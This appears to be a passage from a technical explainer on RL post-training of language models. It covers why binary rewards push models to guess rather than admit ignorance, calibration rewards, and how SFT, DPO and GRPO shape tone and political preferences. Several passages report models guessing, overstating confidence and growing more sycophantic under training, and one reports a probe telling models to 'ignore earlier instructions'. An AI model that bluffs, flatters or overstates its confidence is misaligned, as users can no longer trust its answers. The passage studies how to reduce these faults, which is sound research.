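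An answer that the model never samples earns no reward, so the model must learn to produce it from updates on other answers. Easier problems can provide those updates if they teach steps that the harder ones need. A training set that ranges gradually from easy to hard should therefore extend the model's ability more than one in which every question is either easy or far too hard for the model.

In the largest experiment, *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model directly after pre-training and found both effects in sequence. Its pass@1024 rose early and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. Part of the early rise may have come from the model finishing more of its answers, because they also raised the length limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens during that stage. They still regard knowledge from pre-training as an upper limit.

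The effect of RL also seems to depend on the checkpoint it starts from. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied GRPO at different points. On grade-school mathematics, GRPO raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to the pretrained model, but raised pass@1 and lowered pass@32 when applied after SFT. They attribute this narrowing to SFT, but Yue and colleagues also found narrowing without SFT, though it often appeared only with more than 32 attempts per question.

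Most of the evidence for pure sharpening comes from short runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish a limit on what longer training of larger models can achieve. A run like MBPO's, with about 2,000 simple questions and three hours of training, is more likely to help the model use its existing abilities reliably than to teach it new ones.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing

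If a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, a guess earns 0.25 points on average. "I don't know" earns nothing because it doesn't match the answer key, so guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance, even when the guess has no chance of being correct.

When only correct answers earn a reward, GRPO discourages an honest "I don't know" as strongly as a confident error. In a group of eight with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two that say "I don't know", each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the other six gets −0.58.

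In *Ring-Zero*, for example, the model sometimes gave up and guessed after reasoning for a long time without finding a solution. When asked how many triangles a 10 × 10 grid with one diagonal contains, it wrote that it would make an "educated guess" and answered 20, but the correct answer is 110. The reward gave one point for format and one for correctness, so a guess in the right format earned one point, or two if it was correct.

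The simplest remedy is to charge for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$, answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With $c = 3$, that threshold is 75%:

| Chance of being right | Answering, errors cost nothing | Answering, errors cost 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −2.00 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
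| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

In the group of eight, the advantages then become +1.26 for the correct answers, −0.98 for the wrong ones and +0.70 for the admissions. If all six attempts had been correct, the two admissions would get −1.73, so the rule doesn't reward refusing questions the model can answer. The rule is risky early in training, because a model that solves a question 10% of the time will learn to decline it and stop producing the rare correct answers it could have learned from.

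In a second remedy, the model still answers but also states its confidence. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and that 1 or 0. If the model is right 60% of the time, its average penalty is 0.40 when it claims 100%, 0.33 when it claims 30%, and 0.24, the lowest possible, when it claims 60%. The squared penalty is a *proper scoring rule*, which *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) defines as a rule under which reporting one's true belief is always the best strategy. Many plausible rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference, the same model would do best to claim 100%.

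If a model is right with probability $p$ and states $p$ as its confidence, its average reward under the squared penalty is $p^2$, so being right more often still increases its reward. RLCR, a 2025 method that Fan mentions, trains stated confidence with rules of this kind. The calibration reward in AMIR-GRPO also uses the squared penalty.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can undermine the rule. If the model solves a question 90% of the time, 43% of its groups of eight contain only correct answers. Rewards in these groups vary only with the stated confidence, and the division magnifies those small differences, which pushes confidence towards 100%. In mixed groups, the gap between right and wrong answers makes the standard deviation much larger, so the push towards lower confidence is weaker. The model then learns to overstate its confidence on easy questions and, by the same mechanism,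 to understate it on hard ones. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, avoids this.

Sharpening removes another sign of uncertainty. Before training, a user can ask a question several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. In the example with the subtle condition, a fully sharpened model gives the same answer every time a question is repeated, and it is wrong on 30% of the questions.

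### Tone and values

A verified reward acts on whatever distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A feature that all the answers share, such as a polite tone, largely cancels out of GRPO's update. This helps explain why Bansal and colleagues found that scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics barely changed after GRPO but fell by 4 to 8 points on average after SFT.

But cancellation doesn't prevent a feature from changing. Tone can shift if a particular tone happens to accompany correct answers, or because nothing in the reward opposes the change. The reasoning in *Ring-Zero* included mild profanity, self-praise ("genius") and remarks such as "brain fart", which the researchers attribute to forum text in the pre-training data. The model's answers also kept getting longer on questions it already solved at the first attempt. Side effects can also be beneficial. In MBPO, training on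 closed-ended questions alone reduced invented objects in image descriptions.

It is harder to rely on a verifier for questions about values, even when they have fixed options. A program can check whether a model picked the option in the answer key, but the key only records whose opinion the developer chose. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The study varied one group's share of the training examples from 0% to 100% and trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

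When the models answered directly, every sequence of training stages exaggerated the data's imbalance on the questions the data covered. The effect was strongest after SFT alone or when DPO came last, and weakest when GRPO followed DPO. This doesn't necessarily make GRPO the safer method because, as the study suggests, DPO may leave a model so sure of one option that GRPO's samples hardly differ and provide little signal.

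The same mechanism makes an existing preference hard to remove. The study started from models with different political leanings and trained them on various mixtures of opinions:

- A second round of SFT restored balance from any starting point, with a roughly even mixture.
- DPO on an even mixture left the models close to where they started. The opposing pairs cancel, and DPO measures each change from a reference model that may already have the preference. Removing a strong leaning required a clear majority of opposing opinions.
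- With GRPO in the sequence, some models did not become balanced under any mixture.

Models with the same final preference could also differ in how easy that preference was to change. When prompted to ignore earlier instructions and choose the other side's answer, models that had leaned Democratic since their first training stage switched on 14% of questions, while models that had started out neutral and acquired the same leaning in their second stage switched on 39%. Reversed preferences were especially easy to undo by changing the weights. Scaling down the last update flipped 59% of the answers of models that had gone from Republican to Democratic in two stages, and none of the answers of models that had stayed Republican.

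This suggests that the effects of preference training last better when they agree with what the model learned before. The study doesn't show whether preferences survive training on mathematics, because every stage used opinion questions, but evidence from other models suggests that they do. The rise in sycophancy during Olmo 3's DPO stage persisted through RLVR. Lanchantin and colleagues trained chat skills first, and these improved further during mathematics training. Training on verifiable answers thus seems to preserve both good and bad preferences, at least when it is short.

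### What the stored pairs have to supply

Stored answers can provide solutions that the policy would never sample. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts they tried, unlike the model trained with RLVR. Chosen answers meant to teach new solutions should come from a stronger model or a person, because pairs that the policy wrote itself can only make it more reliable.

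A model trained on another model's solutions may also pick up that model's values. In the study of value preferences, politically slanted models answered 5,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Smaller models from three families were trained on those answers and picked up the slant, although the problems contained no opinions. Checking that every stored solution is correct would not reveal this, so a developer also has to test the model that wrote them.

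Preference pairs can teach a model to admit uncertainty when the online reward doesn't. The verifier's counts show which response to prefer in each pair. If the model solves a question in 15 of 16 attempts, the correct answer should rank above "I don't know"; if it solves the question only once, "I don't know" should rank above the wrong answers. These labels go out of date as the model improves, so a stored pair may still teach it to decline a question it now usually solves. A penalty for wrong answers in the online reward adjusts automatically, so it works better for closed-ended questions, while pairs are more useful for open-ended ones.

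In preference pairs meant to teach tone and values, both answers should be equally correct. If the preferred answer is polite but wrong and the rejected one is blunt but right, the pair conflicts with the verifier, and the model may learn to prefer the error. Mixing pairs that teach tone and values into the verified stage, as MBPO does, provides a signal for those qualities throughout training. A developer who uses these pairs only before the verified stage has to measure tone and values again afterward, because the verified reward doesn't reflect changes in them.
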